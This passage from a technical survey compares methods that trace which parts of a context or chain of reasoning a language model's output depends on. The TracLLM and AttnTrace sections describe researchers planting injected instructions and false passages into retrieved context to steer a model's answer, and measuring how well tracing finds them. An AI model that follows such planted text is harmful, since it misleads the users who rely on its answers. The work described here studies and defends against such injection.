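Greedy rationalization chooses each run in the light of the last. ContextCite, the deletion method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, decides on all its runs in advance. Each run keeps every sentence of the context with probability 1/2. Let v be a list of ones and zeros recording which sentences a run keeps, and let f(v) be the probability of the original response in that run. ContextCite converts the probability to a scale without upper or lower limits,

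g(v) = log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))],

and predicts it by adding up a weight for each sentence that is present, b + w·v. It chooses the weights with a regression called LASSO, which minimizes

average of (g(vᵢ) − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight. A sentence that doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. A larger λ leaves fewer sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the same method to single tokens, they set λ to 0.01.

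The number of runs can be smaller than the number of sentences because most weights are zero. According to statistical theory, about k log d runs are enough for random deletions of this kind, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. If k stays the same, increasing the number of sentences from 98 to 12,374 only about doubles the number of runs needed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. They tested two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods at finding the sentences whose removal most lowered the probability of a statement. It also predicted well what deleting a random set of sentences would do. A smaller test with Llama-3-70B, a much larger model than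 GPT-2, had similar results.

Deleting whole sentences leaves grammatical text, which avoids the worst of the problem with incomplete texts, but it can change the meaning. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John. The predictions were less accurate when the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement depends on more words than it does sentences, and because words depend more on each other than sentences do.

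ContextCite doesn't check that the sentences it selects are sufficient to reproduce the output, and sometimes they aren't. When Llama-3-8B answered questions again from only the highest-scoring sentences, its answers improved, so those sentences can't fully explain the original mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the model had found the right sentences the first time but misinterpreted them because other text distracted it. If so, a sufficient rationale for the wrong answer would have to include some of that distracting text. Running the model once more on only the selected sentences would show whether the answer stays the same.

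### Joint effects

A sum of weights assumes that each sentence or word has the same effect whatever else is present. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives a counterexample in the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the combination.

In a simplified case, the model's sentiment score is +2 when the input contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −2 when it contains only one. Adding "never" raises the score by 4 when "fails" is present and lowers it by 4 when it isn't. The average effect is zero, so LASSO gives both words a weight of zero and selects neither.

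SPEX instead describes the output as a sum of joint effects:

f̂(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of inputs in k that m keeps).

Here m is the set of inputs that a run keeps, and the sum is over a few sets k, each with a strength F(k). The example needs only one term, with k = {never, fails} and F = 2. If the run keeps both words, the sign is (−1)² = 1 and the score is +2. If it keeps only one, the score is −2.

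The right sets are hard to find because n inputs have 2ⁿ of them. SPEX plans its runs so that the strengths fall into 256 buckets, and it can compute the total in each bucket. If only a few sets matter, many buckets contain just one large strength. SPEX then repeats the runs with some inputs switched from kept to hidden or the reverse. Each switch flips the sign of a strength or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs are in that strength's set. The pattern of signs therefore shows which inputs are in the set, and an error-correcting code fixes signs that noise has changed.

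With the settings in the paper, SPEX needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs, or about 25,500 for 100 inputs and 38,300 for 1,000. But it predicted the model's output on new random deletions up to 20% more accurately than methods that score inputs one at a time. For one question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest three-way effect involved exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

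SPEX also helped explain an error by GPT-4o mini. The prompt changed the trolley problem so that the trolley rolls away from the five people, leaving no reason to pull the lever. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Single-word scores traced the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the changed one.

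Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number by a factor of about ten. They noticed that joint effects tend to build on smaller ones, so if a set of three inputs matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. On average, more than 80% of the sets obtained by removing one input from an important set were also important.

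Decision trees are good at learning this kind of pattern because each branch adds a condition to those above it. ProxySPEX runs the model on inputs with random parts deleted, then trains a series of small trees to predict the results, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It then extracts the joint effects from the trees. With the same number of runs, its predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than LASSO's, and they kept improving with more runs after LASSO's had stopped.

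For about 100 inputs, the costs compare as follows.

| Method | Runs of the model | What the runs explain |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization, 7-token rationale | about 700, on 7 tokens or fewer | one output token |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | any statement in the response |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,300 | one chosen output score |
| SPEX | about 25,500 | one chosen output score |

Joint effects also make the explanation longer. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 of them to keep the accuracy of the full set, which would use up a budget of 200 edges on one output, and each effect can involve several words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading them by hand is slow, and that SPEX can fail when the effects aren't sparse. Both methods also replace words with a mask symbol. DistilBERT, the model in their film review tests, was trained on texts with masked words, but generative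 models such as Llama weren't, so the problem of incomplete texts remains for those models.

In most question answering, where a few sentences each contribute a fact, ContextCite's simpler fit is probably good enough and needs far fewer model runs. Measuring joint effects is worth the extra runs when the selected sentences do not reproduce the output.

### How much recent context a prediction needs

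All these methods search the whole context, but many predictions need only the end of it. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the end is needed. They gave a model the last 32 tokens of a text, then gradually more, until it predicted the actual next token with a probability at least 0.2 above that of any other token. They call the number of tokens required the "minimal context length".

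For contexts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used news, stories, encyclopedia articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and books.

A window of 96 tokens is a sufficient subset, so the smallest rationale has at most 96 tokens. When the last 96 tokens are enough to determine a prediction, greedy rationalization can search only those, which cuts the candidates per step from 12,374 to 96, a factor of almost 130. A program could try the recent window first and search the rest of the text only if that fails.

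Vakilian and colleagues calculated this percentage only from cases in which the model, given the full context, confidently predicted the right token. These are likely to include many easy cases, such as the end of a common phrase. They also measured how much context the model needs to give all the likely next tokens probabilities similar to those it gives with the full context, not just to rank the same token first. Predictions needed more context by this measure, and under the strictest setting many needed nearly all of it.

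A window of recent tokens can also be sufficient without being informative. In the reply "I don't know", the words "I don't" may be enough to predict "know". That rationale is correct, but it doesn't explain why the system gave that reply. Whether a selection method should trace "I don't" back to the question is a separate dispute.

### A rationale for every output token

The most obvious objection to this approach is that a separate rationale for each output token again produces a list too long to read, even though each rationale is readable by itself. For an answer of 500 tokens, the rationales contain 9,000 edges at 18 tokens each, as in the stories, and 3,500 even at 7 tokens each.

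One reply is to leave out tokens that the model can predict from recent context. Vakilian and colleagues compare the model's probabilities given the last 32 tokens with those given the full context, and treat a large difference as a sign that a prediction depends on something further back. They use this comparison to improve the model's answers, but a program could also use it to choose which tokens get a rationale. If a quarter of the 500 tokens qualified and each rationale had 7 tokens, about 875 edges would remain, which is still over four times a budget of 200.

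Another reply is to explain a whole statement at once. ContextCite does this by using the probability of the full statement instead of that of a single token. The same 32 runs serve the entire response, so explaining another statement takes only a new regression on probabilities already recorded. If an answer of 500 tokens contains 20 sentences, and each depends on five sentences of the context, the reader has 100 edges to look at. Explaining whole statements loses some detail, because a statement's score doesn't show which of its words depended on which sentence of the context.

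A single rationale for the complete output, as in the work of Alfageeh and colleagues, would be the shortest possible list. But that rationale has to contain everything that any part of the output depends on, so it grows with the number of distinct points in the output. If a summary draws on every section of a report, its smallest sufficient context could be a large part of the report. The objection is therefore strongest against rationales for single tokens, and much weaker when both the output and the context are divided into larger units.

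## The case for sentences and passages instead of tokens

Someone checking a summary against a report usually wants to know which sentence or paragraph a claim came from. A graph of tokens is much more detailed than that and has millions of edges. The case for larger units is that the graph is unreadable because its nodes are too small, so each node should be a sentence or a passage, with words shown only where the reader needs them.

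Suppose a context of 12,000 tokens consists of 600 sentences of 20 tokens each, and an answer of 500 tokens consists of 25 sentences. The bipartite graph between them has 6 million edges if its nodes are tokens, but only 15,000 if they are sentences. That is still 75 times a budget of 200 edges, so selection is still necessary. But showing the eight strongest sources of each answer sentence would use exactly 200 edges.

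Larger units also save computation. A method that scores the 600 sentences, keeps the best ten and then scores their 200 tokens scores 800 units instead of all 12,000 tokens. Starting from 60 paragraphs of ten sentences saves more. If the method keeps five paragraphs (50 sentences) and then ten of those sentences (200 tokens), it scores 60 + 50 + 200 = 310 units. However, this coarse-to-fine approach cannot correct an early mistake, because it never examines the words inside a paragraph it has dropped.

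### Scoring sentences, then splitting the best

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a coarse-to-fine method for explaining summaries and answers based on a supplied text. In one example, the question is "Where was Beyoncé born?" and the context has two sentences. The first describes her as a singer, songwriter and actress, and the second mentions that she grew up in Houston. Given only the first sentence, the model replies that the answer isn't in the context. The second sentence therefore matters, so MExGen splits it into pieces such as "Born", "raised" and "in Houston" to see which matter.

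MExGen can divide a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, it follows the grammatical structure of a sentence, cuts off branches of up to ten words and rejoins fragments that belong together. It ignores punctuation and, for question answering, the question.

To score a unit, MExGen needs a number that changes when the unit is missing. If the model reveals its probabilities, this number is the average log-probability of the original output's tokens,

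S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the shortened input and ℓ is the length of the output y. Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen lets the model write a new output and measures how similar it is to the original, for example with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their vectors. Such measures can penalize harmless changes. In the Beyoncé illustration, the answer "She was born in Houston" scores 0.4 because the original was "She was born and raised in Houston".

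The simplest of MExGen's three scoring methods removes one unit at a time. C-LIME removes up to two or three units at once and fits a linear model to the results, using about five or ten runs per unit. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over runs in which some of its neighbours are also missing. MExGen then splits the highest-scoring units and scores their parts. It splits one sentence for question answering and the top quarter of the sentences for summaries by larger models. That quarter would be 150 sentences in the 600-sentence example, so long texts would need a fixed limit instead.

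Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which divides text into spans of tokens without regard to grammar, on summarizing news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. They deleted up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the curve of the change in the output, where a larger area is better. MExGen had the larger area in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

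| Task | Model | MExGen with C-LIME | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing XSUM articles | DistilBART | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Summarizing XSUM articles | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Summarizing CNN/Daily Mail articles | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| Summarizing CNN/Daily Mail articles | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 38.5 |

MExGen also did better than asking the model to rank the units itself. For DeepSeek-V3, MExGen scored 12.7 on XSUM and 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 10.5 and 13.5 for the model's own ranking.

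These results support MExGen as a whole more than they support larger units. An existing version of LIME did clearly worse than C-LIME when given the same sentences and phrases and the same number of runs, so part of the advantage comes from removing only a few units at a time. None of the comparisons scored every token separately.

The researchers also showed highlighted news articles to 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company. Of these, 57% judged the explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on log-probability, and 35% said the reverse. In the automatic tests, log-probability had done better, and it did well whichever measure the researchers used to evaluate it. The participants couldn't see how the model worked, so they were judging what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility rather than faithfulness. The choice between the two measures matters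 because the rankings they produced for DistilBART had a correlation of only 0.58.

Participants also chose between highlights on whole sentences and highlights that broke the top sentences into phrases. They preferred the version with phrases by 56% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests many readers are content with sentences, though the study didn't offer them highlights on every token.

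### Letting a smaller model narrow the text

Coarse-to-fine scoring still requires many runs of the model on a long text. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model for most of these runs. Its example is a question about which state's law governs a 6,000-word contract. LIME would need one coefficient per word, and 1,000 runs are far too few to estimate 6,000 coefficients reliably.

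Focus-LIME first runs the smaller model, or proxy, on versions of the contract with paragraphs missing. It keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, splits them into sentences and repeats the process until the remaining text is short enough. It then runs the target model, whose answer needs explaining, on versions with random words deleted from the remaining passages and the rest of the contract left in place.

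Liu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o as the target. Deleting the ten highest-ranked words from a contract lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by 0.221 on average, and deleting 100 lowered it by 0.753. For scientific papers, the drops were 0.102 and 0.408. Ordinary LIME scored zero throughout, as did explanations made with the proxy alone, even with 10,000 runs. These are weak baselines, since 100 words picked almost at random from 6,000 will usually miss the clause that matters. A method that deleted the top few sentences would have been a harder test.

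The more informative comparison is with a version that uses no proxy. On contracts, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words, it scored 0.489, against 0.481 with the proxy. Liu and colleagues describe this version inconsistently. In one place they say it deletes words from the full document, which would make it much like the ordinary LIME that scored zero. In another they say the target model does the narrowing itself, which fits the result better. If they tested the second version, using the proxy reduced accuracy very little.

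They also compared the selected words with the passages that lawyers had marked as evidence. As the list of selected words grew to twice the length of the marked passage, the share of the lawyers' words it contained rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The 0.43 is hard to interpret because the paper gives the length of that list as 50% of the marked passage in one place and 100% in another. At 50%, the list could contain at most half of the lawyers' words, so 0.43 would be close to the maximum, whereas at 100% it would mean the list missed more than half of the words it could have contained.

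The main danger is that the proxy drops text that the target model used. Suppose a contract's governing-law clause refers to "the State", which is defined 20 pages earlier as Illinois. The target uses both passages, but the proxy relies on the heading "Governing Law" and drops the definition. The definition then stays in the text in every run of the target, so its effect is never measured. The deletion test wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because deleting the clause's words still changes the answer.

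Liu and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Running the target once more without the text the proxy discarded would give a partial check. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on some of that text.

### Searching over passages

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the target model itself to narrow the text, but scores groups of passages instead of single ones. To find the K passages that contributed most to an output, it splits the text into a few groups, keeps the K groups with the highest scores, splits each of these in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. For 200 passages and K = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and scores at most 58 groups in total.

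Scoring the groups is difficult because passages can work together or duplicate one another. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together support the output "Alice is taller than Charlie", but neither does alone. A method that tests each passage by itself therefore misses both. If two passages give the same release date for a television series, removing either one changes little, so a method that removes one passage at a time misses both.

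Shapley values handle both cases by adding the groups to the input in many random orders and averaging how much each one raises the probability of the output. But when "Bob is taller than Charlie" is added before the other fact, it raises the probability only a little, which lowers its average. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the increases. It also runs the search with several scoring methods and keeps each passage's highest score.

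Wang and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values finds the right passages in two cases, provided K is large enough. In one, the model produces the output only if all of certain passages are present. In the other, any one of them is enough. Many real outputs fit neither case, such as a claim that needs any two of three passages.

To know the true cause of an output, the researchers planted text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted the same instruction five times into documents averaging 11,214 words. In another test, they added five passages with false information to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages per question. Precision is the share of the five selected passages that contained planted text.

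| Method | Precision, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false information | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Testing each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |

TracLLM did no better on the instructions than testing each passage alone, and took almost 100 times as long. Each planted text was usually enough by itself to produce the wrong answer, so TracLLM's more elaborate search had little more to find. That search should be more useful when the evidence is spread over several passages.

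Removing one passage at a time did badly because the other copies kept the answer the same. MExGen may have the same problem, since it chooses sentences this way for larger models. If a document states a fact twice, both sentences may score near zero, and MExGen would then never split either.

### Combining the scores of tokens

A method that deletes whole sentences scores each sentence directly. Attention and gradients give scores for tokens, so someone must decide how to combine them into sentence scores.

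| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of 0.6, nineteen of 0 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| B | twenty of 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | four of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum selects B, the mean selects C and the maximum selects A. The sum favours long sentences, while the mean hides a single decisive word among many unimportant ones. The maximum finds that word, but it misses evidence spread over a whole sentence, and one noisy score can make it select the wrong sentence. The maximum is probably the best choice when the output is a number copied from a report, and the sum is better when the output describes the mood of a passage.

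Scores can also cancel out. If a sentence contains one token with a score of +0.5 and another with −0.5, the sum is zero and the sentence is dropped, even though both tokens mattered. In a review that calls a film "gripping but badly acted", "gripping" might push the model towards a positive verdict and "badly" might push it away. Adding absolute values would give the sentence a score of 1.0 and keep it. But noise would no longer cancel out, so twenty meaningless scores of +0.05 or −0.05 would also add up to 1.0.

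Deleting the whole sentence doesn't solve this, because the output stays the same if the two words have equal and opposite effects. A score of zero is then correct for the sentence as a whole, but it doesn't show that its words work against each other. MExGen also doesn't split sentences with strongly negative scores, because it splits only those with the highest scores.

As a compromise between the mean and the maximum, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, average the attention weights of only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. They also noticed that when several passages would lead to the same output, those passages share the attention and each looks weaker. They therefore calculate the scores on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages, and average the results.

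On the planted false information, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for a plain average over all tokens and 0.80 for TracLLM. It took 8.1 seconds per answer. Both changes contributed to this result. In a separate test with planted instructions, using five tokens instead of the whole passage improved precision by 10% and recall by 7%. Using five to ten tokens worked about equally well.

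A score that identifies the right passage may not identify the words that matter within it. The researchers found attention sinks at full stops and similar tokens, and they suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information about the sentence. This helps AttnTrace find passages, but the token with the highest attention might be a full stop. Once attention has found the passage, deletion would be a safer way to find the word that mattered.

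AttnTrace can't read a commercial model's attention weights, so it gives the text and the model's answer to Llama-3.1-8B and uses Llama's attention instead. This worked about as well for GPT-5's answers as for Llama's own. But a planted instruction that dictates an answer is likely to stand out to any model, so the result doesn't show that Llama could identify what GPT-5 relied on in an ordinary document.

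### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

The larger units discussed so far are all parts of the input. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and every step can depend on earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) divides this reasoning into sentences. It argues that a sentence often corresponds to one step of reasoning, whereas a token is less coherent and a paragraph may mix several steps.

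The study examined 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model to ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For a solution of that length, a token graph has about 8.9 million edges and a sentence graph has about 10,300, which is still about 50 times as many as a reader could follow.

The researchers measured a sentence's importance in three ways:

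- **Resampling.** They let the model continue 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from just before it, then compared the final answers. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, since the model often wrote the same thing again in other words.
- **Attention.** They averaged the attention between the tokens of every pair of sentences and looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence scores highly if later sentences attend to it through these "receiver heads".
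- **Suppression.** They blocked all attention to the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

In the resampling test, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than calculations did. Receiver heads also attended more to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which reuses the attention score, likewise finds that many influential sentences are about planning or self-reflection.

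Calculations ranked highest in an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the number the answer needs while an earlier plan made it almost certain that the model would do that calculation. The calculations are more useful for finding an arithmetic mistake, and the plans for explaining why the model took a particular approach.

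The three measures agreed only weakly about individual sentences. The correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver-head attention and 0.20 for suppression. For suppression, it rose to 0.34 among sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these figures substantial, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect influence, while suppression is meant to isolate direct influence. Even so, the strongest edges in a sentence graph probably depend a good deal on the measure used.

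Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Using sentences instead of tokens makes it feasible, but one solution still requires about 14,400 continuations (100 from each of 144 positions), many of them thousands of tokens long.

### Where a unit begins and ends

The person making the graph decides how to divide the text into units, and this can change what the reader sees. Suppose a report says "The plant closed in 2019. It had employed 400 people", and a summary says that 400 people lost their jobs when the plant closed. If each of the report's two sentences scores 0.3 and an unrelated sentence scores 0.4, the unrelated sentence ranks first. Treated as one unit, the two sentences about the plant could score 0.6 and rank first instead.

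Some texts have no obvious units. A sentence in a contract can run to 200 words, and computer code and tables have no sentences. The tests of TracLLM and AttnTrace cut long documents every 100 words, which can split a sentence in two, while Tang and colleagues use whole turns of a conversation. AttnTrace did about equally well with sentences, passages and paragraphs, but the task was again to find planted text. For an ordinary document, it would be sensible to try two ways of dividing the text and check whether the same parts rank highest.

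An edge between sentences also doesn't show which word mattered. Suppose one sentence of the football report lists field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. An edge from that sentence to the answer "21 yards" is enough to check that the report supports the answer. If the model had answered "25 yards", the edge would lead to the same sentence and wouldn't help explain the mistake. The reader would need scores for the individual numbers and for "shortest" in the question. MExGen wouldn't score "shortest" because it leaves the question out.

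## Whether influence through earlier output must be counted before selecting

Walker and Ewetz tested their graphs on questions that take several steps to answer. One is about a 2004 film in which Kam Heskin plays Paige Morgan. The model has to find the director's first name and count the letters between the first and the last. The prompt mentions in one place that Heskin played Morgan in "The Prince and Me", and in another that Martha Coolidge directed it. A model that reasons before it answers will probably write "Martha" and then count the four letters of "arth". By then it can take the name from its own text, so the strongest edges into the answer may start in the reasoning, and the edges from the prompt may all be weak.

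To show a reader a small part of this graph, one can select from only the direct edges, or first add up the influence that reached the answer through text the model had already written. Researchers disagree about which to do, and the two approaches can select different parts of the prompt.

### Two small examples

Suppose an answer token gets 0.1 of its weight from the prompt token p1, 0.3 from p2 and 0.6 from an earlier output token. That output token got 0.9 of its own weight from p1 and 0.1 from p2. By direct influence, p2 matters three times as much as p1. Adding the paths through the earlier output token reverses the order:

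- p1: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64
- p2: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

A reader who sees only one prompt token would see p2 under the first approach and p1 under the second.

In the second example, the answer gets 0.2 of its weight from p2 and 0.08 from each of ten output tokens that depend entirely on p1. A threshold of 0.1 deletes all ten of those edges and leaves only p2 connected to the answer, although p1 carries 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 of the influence. Here the graph included the edges between output tokens, and the mistake was to prune before adding up the influence along the paths.

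A lower threshold would keep p1, but the graph would then include 20 edges for that one source. If the ten output tokens form a sentence, treating them as one unit and adding their weights keeps p1 with a single edge of 0.8. This doesn't work if the tokens are scattered over several pages of reasoning.

There are also good reasons to select on direct edges. Someone who wants to know why the model miscounted the letters in "Martha" needs to see which tokens the count directly depended on, and the sentence about Kam Heskin doesn't show that. Direct edges are also closer to what an attribution method measures, whereas calculating total influence requires assuming that weights can be multiplied along a path.

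Multiplying weights along a path can give a misleading total even when each direct edge is right. For example, a prompt might give a date as 21/3 and ask for months in words. The model writes "March" in its reasoning, with the date and the instruction each supplying half of the weight, and then concludes from "March" alone that the event took place in spring. Multiplying the weights gives the instruction half the credit for "spring", but the model would presumably have reached the same conclusion from "3", because the conclusion depended on which month it was and not on how the model wrote it.

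The surest way to measure total influence is to change the prompt, have the model regenerate the whole text, and see whether the answer changes. Bogdan and colleagues did something similar by resampling sentences of reasoning, and needed about 14,400 continuations for one solution. The methods below are attempts to estimate total influence with less computation.

### Adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz call the usual way of explaining a longer output "row attribution". This method scores every earlier token for each output token, discards the scores of tokens the model wrote, and adds up the rest. Their alternative, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), keeps the scores between output tokens and uses them to pass influence back to the prompt.

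CAGE takes the scores from any attribution method, sets the negative ones to zero and divides each output token's incoming scores by their sum. The results form a matrix A, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge from token j to token i. Rows for prompt tokens contain only zeros. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along all paths of two edges, A³ gives the paths of three edges, and so on. The total influence is

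Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum always ends, because edges only run forward and no path can have more edges than there are tokens.

In the first example, the answer's row of A contains 0.1 for p1, 0.3 for p2 and 0.6 for the earlier output token. Its row of A² contains 0.54 for p1 and 0.06 for p2, and A³ is zero. Adding the two rows gives 0.64 for p1 and 0.36 for p2, as before. For each output token, the prompt tokens' totals sum to 1, so one can read them as shares of the credit. Once the matrix exists, explaining a different part of the output only requires adding up different rows.

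These totals identify the prompt tokens worth showing, but they don't provide a readable graph. Walker and Ewetz suggest making the graph readable by removing edges below a threshold between 0 and 1. Applying that threshold to the direct weights would repeat the mistake in the second example. It would be safer to select p1 by its total of 0.8 and draw the ten weak paths as one line.

### What the weights leave out

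Setting negative scores to zero can remove the strongest influence on a token. If the influences on an output token have scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.9, CAGE converts them to shares of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Zeroing also removes paths with two negative steps. For example, a prompt word may make the model less likely to write an objection that would have made the answer less likely. The word then indirectly makes the answer more likely, but the graph contains neither edge.

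Dividing by the sum also means that the shares no longer reflect how strongly a token depended on anything. Raw scores of 2 and 1 give the same shares as scores of 0.002 and 0.001. An output token that the model would have written after almost any prompt therefore passes on just as much influence as one that depended heavily on the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz accept these losses because the alternative is unstable. In one of their examples without either step, negative scores repeatedly changed sign along the paths and cancelled the influence of important sentences. Other values grew so large that one irrelevant sentence appeared to explain everything.

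The paper's results are less clear-cut. It used the deletion test, where a smaller area is better, on 100 questions of the Kam Heskin kind. With scores from replacing sentences, the full method reduced the area from 0.241 to 0.186 for Qwen3 8B, while leaving out the division reduced it only to 0.212. With scores that combine attention and gradients, leaving out the division was slightly better than including it (0.346 against 0.351). For the larger Qwen3 14B, the area with these combined scores was 0.332 either way. The results support the paper's conclusion that relaxing the constraints consistently makes the explanations worse only for scores from replacing sentences.

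### Two different gains

The summary of CAGE's results lists average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, a figure from a test of coverage. The gains in the deletion tests are much smaller.

The coverage test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. A relevant sentence counts as covered if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times 1/n, where n is the number of relevant sentences. With three relevant sentences, that range is 1/6 to 1/2. CAGE had better coverage than row attribution in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method, and the relative gains averaged 40%.

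Most of this gain came from two of the five attribution methods, which replace parts of the text and measure the effect. These two had the lowest initial coverage on most models, and their coverage rose by 84% and 90% on average. The two methods that use gradients gained about 6% on average.

A method can also score well on the test by spreading attribution evenly. For a prompt with three relevant and two irrelevant sentences, a method that gave each sentence a share of 0.2 would get a perfect score, since 0.2 lies between 1/6 and 1/2. This works whenever the irrelevant sentences don't outnumber the relevant ones, as in the problem that Walker and Ewetz show, where the two kinds alternate. Summing over many paths may well spread the attribution, so some of the 40% could come from evenness rather than from finding the right sentences.

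In the deletion tests, CAGE outperformed row attribution by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other tasks, answering multi-step questions and listing facts from the prompt. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

An example from the fact-listing task also shows how the two approaches differ in meaning. The prompt contained five facts, and the researchers supplied an output that repeated the second, third and fifth. They then asked what explained the third and fifth facts in that output. Row attribution pointed to facts three and five in the prompt. CAGE also pointed to fact two, which Walker and Ewetz take as a sign that the model keeps track of what it has already listed. Including fact two helps explain why the model would list facts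 three and five next, but it would distract someone checking where those two facts came from.

### Following influence for a few hops

CAGE needs scores for every output token, so explaining a 500-token answer using integrated gradients with 20 steps per token takes 10,000 gradient calculations. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for a 5,000-token output. They also measured how much is missed by counting only direct influence when a model reasons at length.

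In one experiment, Qwen3 8B had to find several pieces of information scattered through a long text, either answering at once or reasoning first. It answered correctly both ways. When the answer was traced back with AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method, the reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution, and more than 90% as the reasoning grew longer. When only the prompt tokens were ranked, the share of key tokens in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. A random ranking would place 10% of them there, so the direct scores had become useless for finding the source.

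Their method, FlashTrace, makes two changes. The first is to explain a whole span of output at once. It builds on Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, which score a source by how close its contribution is to the vector it helps to form. When an attention head copies information from token j to token i, it adds the vector αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ depends only on the source. For all the tokens in a span S, the contribution is therefore

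Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ Σ αᵢⱼ, summed over i in S.

The program computes vⱼ once and multiplies it by the summed attention weights. With M target tokens and a context of N tokens, the work grows with N instead of M × N.

Summing the target tokens' vectors before scoring can hide influence when those vectors point in opposite directions. Suppose one source adds (2, 0) to the first target token, another adds (−2, 0) to the second, and nothing else contributes. The summed target is (0, 0), so both sources score zero, although each would get full credit if the targets were scored separately.

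The second change is to repeat the calculation. FlashTrace first traces the answer back to the prompt and the reasoning. It then weights the reasoning tokens by their scores, treats the weighted reasoning as the new target and traces that back. Each repetition, or hop, takes about as much computation as running the model once over the text. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods, and find that even a single hop makes the explanation more faithful.

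The number of hops needed to trace an answer back to the prompt depends on the reasoning. If a prompt token influenced one output token, which influenced a second, then a third and finally the answer, the first pass reaches only the third output token, and reaching the prompt takes three more hops. Many chains are shorter than they appear from the text, because the model can attend to the prompt at any point.

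### Keeping the response fixed

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much less likely the model's response would be without certain prompt tokens, and divides that difference among the tokens. The model computes the log-probability of the same response twice, first with the original prompt and then with every token under study replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. The token scores add up to the measured change in log-probability and, unlike those in CAGE and FlashTrace, can be negative.

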